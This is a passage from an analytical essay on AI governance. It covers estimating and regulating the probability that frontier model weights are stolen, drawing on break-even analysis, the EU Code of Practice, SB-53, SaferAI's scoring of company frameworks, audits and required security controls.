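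The US Departments of Homeland Security and State published the final rule in April 2008. They wrote that they could not estimate how much the rule would lower the probability of an attack. There had been few attacks to learn from, the records did not show whether a passport requirement would have stopped them, and terrorists' motives and opportunities could change. Instead, the departments reported a required reduction of 3% to 34%. When a member of the public asked for an independent assessment of the security benefit, they replied that neither the president's order on regulation nor the budget office's guidance required one.

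*Documents Required for Travelers Departing From or Arriving in the United States* (2008), a Government Accountability Office review for Congress, concluded that the departments had followed the required procedures. It also listed a benefit unrelated to terrorism, shorter waits at the border, which could be worth $2.4 billion to $3.3 billion between 2009 and 2018. The rule would cost $2.7 billion to $3.3 billion between 2005 and 2018. If those savings were real, the rule would need to prevent very little terrorism to justify its cost.

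The break-even analysis for the border rule satisfied a procedural requirement but did not decide anything. Congress had already ordered the change, and the departments never argued that a 3% or 34% reduction was likely. LaTourrette and Willis acknowledged this limit, writing that a break-even analysis shows what a regulation needs to achieve, "not what it actually will achieve".

A regulator could justify a rule on protecting model weights in the same way. If the expected loss from theft were $10 billion a year at each developer, a rule that cost each one $0.5 billion a year would have to prevent 5% of thefts to break even. That would be easy for controls to achieve against criminals, but the regulator would still need evidence that they could achieve it against a leading state.

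### What current rules ask for

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and Schaake chaired the working groups named in its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

A company that signs has to write a framework explaining which risks it will accept and why. It divides risks into tiers and describes the protections it would need for each. It also estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. These estimates can be ranges of dates or probability distributions, but the company has to state its assumptions and uncertainties. Before it puts a model on the market, it has to identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, add protections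 and assess the risks again.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must base the tiers on what their models can do, make them measurable and set them in advance. That prevents a company from raising its tolerance just before a release. But each company chooses how much risk it will accept, so the Code sets no common limit on breach probability. Tiers based on capabilities also mostly concern *L*, not *p*.

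Under the Code, a developer that cannot estimate *p* still has to protect its weights. The Code recognises the precautionary principle where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment. It also calls for state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a company can conclusively rule out a risk with less advanced ones.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework too, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and company frameworks served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act, which takes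 effect in January 2027.

Fining developers for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make vague ones, because a regulator can more easily show that a developer missed a numerical target than that its security was not "adequate". The fine is also small compared with the cost of strong protection. A developer that promised the $0.5 billion protection and never bought it would save 500 times the maximum fine in a year.

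### What companies have promised

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues tested how vague the promises are by scoring 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which their organisation, SaferAI, had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

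| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The last row covers the numbers that would let outsiders hold a company to a standard. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state the most risk it would tolerate, as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on this. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining a measurable condition. Several compared their risks with their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry. If each of five companies in turn accepted 10% more risk than the one before, the last would accept about 46% more than the first.

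They also wanted companies to link two kinds of threshold, so that when a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of protection has to reach a matching level. For example, a developer could promise that once a model can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, its security will have to withstand 50 separate attempts by hired attackers to extract a dummy copy of the model's weights. If all 50 failed, the developer could be 95% confident that attackers of that skill, using those methods, would succeed in fewer than about 6% of attempts. An outsider could check this promise, and nobody would have to estimate how often real thieves attack.

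Stelling and colleagues assessed what the companies' documents promised. A company may do more or less than it has written down, so the low scores do not show that the companies protect their weights badly. They also judged companies by SaferAI's view of good risk management, which favours explicit tolerances. A company that left these out because it thinks nobody can estimate such probabilities honestly would therefore score badly. Anthropic has since replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

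### A method that outsiders can check

Murray and several of his colleagues at SaferAI also worked on the method for estimating AI risks that appeared in the same month. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the danger, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each stage succeeds, and the damage from a success.
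3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what AI adds, such as scores on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each quantity changes as the indicators rise.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation to get a range of possible harm.

The experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for each quantity. Murray and colleagues also try using language models as extra estimators, after comparing them with human experts. They have applied the method mainly to cyber attacks that use AI, but its structure also suits the theft of model weights.

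Suppose five groups each try to steal a developer's weights twice a year. Each attempt has a 30% chance of getting into the developer's systems, a 10% chance of then reaching the weights, and a 10% chance of then getting them out. An attempt therefore succeeds 0.3% of the time, and ten attempts give a breach probability of about 3% a year. If a new AI model doubles the chance of success at each of the first two stages, the breach probability rises to about 11%.

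The separate steps can be more useful than the total. A sceptic might accept every figure except the last, believing that limits on outgoing data would stop 99 in 100 thieves who had reached the weights. The sceptic's breach probability is then only 0.3%. The two sides disagree by a factor of ten, but they know that a test of the data limits could settle it. If they had said only that theft was "likely" or "unlikely", they might not have found out why they disagreed. The record of attempts that Khanna requested from developers would help them estimate the first two figures.

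Murray and colleagues also point out that numerical predictions can be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage hardly changes, someone can look for the mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This advantage is smaller for weight theft because many thefts might never be discovered, but a developer can still compare its forecast of attempts with the number it detects.

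Some people hope regulators will eventually set limits like those in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Breach probabilities are harder to establish, because engineers can test how often a pump fails, while attackers adapt to new defences. To confirm a breach probability below 1% a year, a regulator would need about 300 developer-years without a theft. With twelve developers, that would take 25 years, and the result would hold only if every theft were detected.

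### False precision and convenient numbers

The 3% figure above looks more reliable than it is. If each of its five inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could easily be 12 times too high or too low. That spread is wider than the plausible range of 0.5% to 20%, so the calculation has not narrowed the range. If the same experts made similar mistakes about every input, the error could be larger still. Simulation can show how uncertainties in the inputs combine, but it can't correct an input that everyone has misjudged, and Murray and colleagues accept that there is little data for checking such models.

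An analyst can also choose assumptions that give a convenient answer, even when the arithmetic is correct. LaTourrette and Willis unintentionally show how easy this would be. With the same level of terrorism risk, the border rule had to reduce losses by 17% if they counted only medical costs and lost work, but by 7% if they used a high value for a life and included lost quality of life. They also expressed the benefit as the number of nuclear explosions prevented. With an average loss of $42 billion, the rule had to prevent one every 100 years. With the largest loss in the model, $625 billion, it had to prevent only one every 1,400 years, and an official who wanted the rule could have quoted that figure alone.

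The temptation is strongest when a particular result would seriously harm the person producing it. Karnofsky, for example, felt pressure under Anthropic's old policy to find that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities. The pressure also affected judgements about safeguards, because the company could avoid a pause by concluding that they would be strong enough in time. Williams and Freund, who work outside the company, agree that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed.

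A limit on the breach probability would create the same incentive. Suppose a developer had to pause if *p* was above 1%, and its analysts could honestly defend anything from 0.5% to 2%. They could report 0.9% without lying. A regulator might notice if several developers reported figures just below the limit, but it would struggle to prove that any one figure was wrong.

False precision and distortion need different remedies. A wider range better reflects what analysts don't know, but a company under pressure can still shift the whole range downwards. Removing the penalty for a high estimate reduces that pressure, but it doesn't correct analysts' honest mistakes.

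### Ranges, auditors and required controls

Publishing a range is the easiest improvement. If a developer reports that *p* is between 0.5% and 20%, and explains what would have to be true at each end, a reader can compare the whole range with a measure's break-even probability. But nobody can hold a company accountable for a range as wide as 0.01% to 60%, because it will almost never be wrong.

Anthropic has tried to make it easier to be honest about risk. Its new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the current level of risk, whatever it is, where the old approach was to argue that the company had met a standard. Karnofsky expects a high risk to be easier to admit when the admission doesn't trigger an unreasonable penalty. But Williams and Freund think that a report that describes the risk as unacceptable but still defends releasing the model will cause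 less alarm than a pause would.

They also worry that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". An independent reviewer has to examine a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. A model counts as highly capable only if it can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams in fields that matter to international security.

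*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify companies' claims about safety and security, including protection against model theft. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level requires more access to private information and a broader look at the company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

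An auditor can check many of the claims behind *p*, but can't observe *p* itself any better than the developer can. For the 3% estimate above, an auditor could count the attempted intrusions in the company's logs, repeat the test of the data limits and interview the experts about figures that seem too convenient. Intelligence agencies are better placed than an auditor to judge how badly a foreign state wants the weights.

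A company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and new ways to pay auditors. Auditors who know how a developer guards its weights also become targets for anyone who wants to steal the weights. Some of that information may have to stay at the company, where only part of the audit team can see it. Freund and Murray both co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing*, which makes the support for auditing less independent than it looks.

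Requiring controls avoids most of the argument about probability. An auditor can establish whether a second person has to approve access to the weights, or how fast data can leave a building, without knowing *p*. A company also has less to gain from a low estimate if it must install the controls anyway. RAND's SL3 framework could serve as a starting list. Karnofsky thinks regulators will find it much easier to require practices that developers already follow, which favours SL3 over anything designed to stop leading states. Anthropic's new policy is consistent with this, since it keeps the ASL-3 protections as a firm commitment but moves RAND's SL4 to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

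The choice of which controls to require still depends partly on how likely theft is. But a regulator would have to judge that only once for the whole industry, and it would not lose money by concluding that theft is likely.

A fixed list of controls can become outdated quickly, and a company can install everything on it without becoming much safer. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets companies use other methods if they can demonstrate equal or better results. A developer that wanted to replace a standard control with its own would have to show that the new one stopped at least as many thefts. It would need a good estimate of *r*, which it could get partly from red-team tests, but it would not need to estimate *p*.
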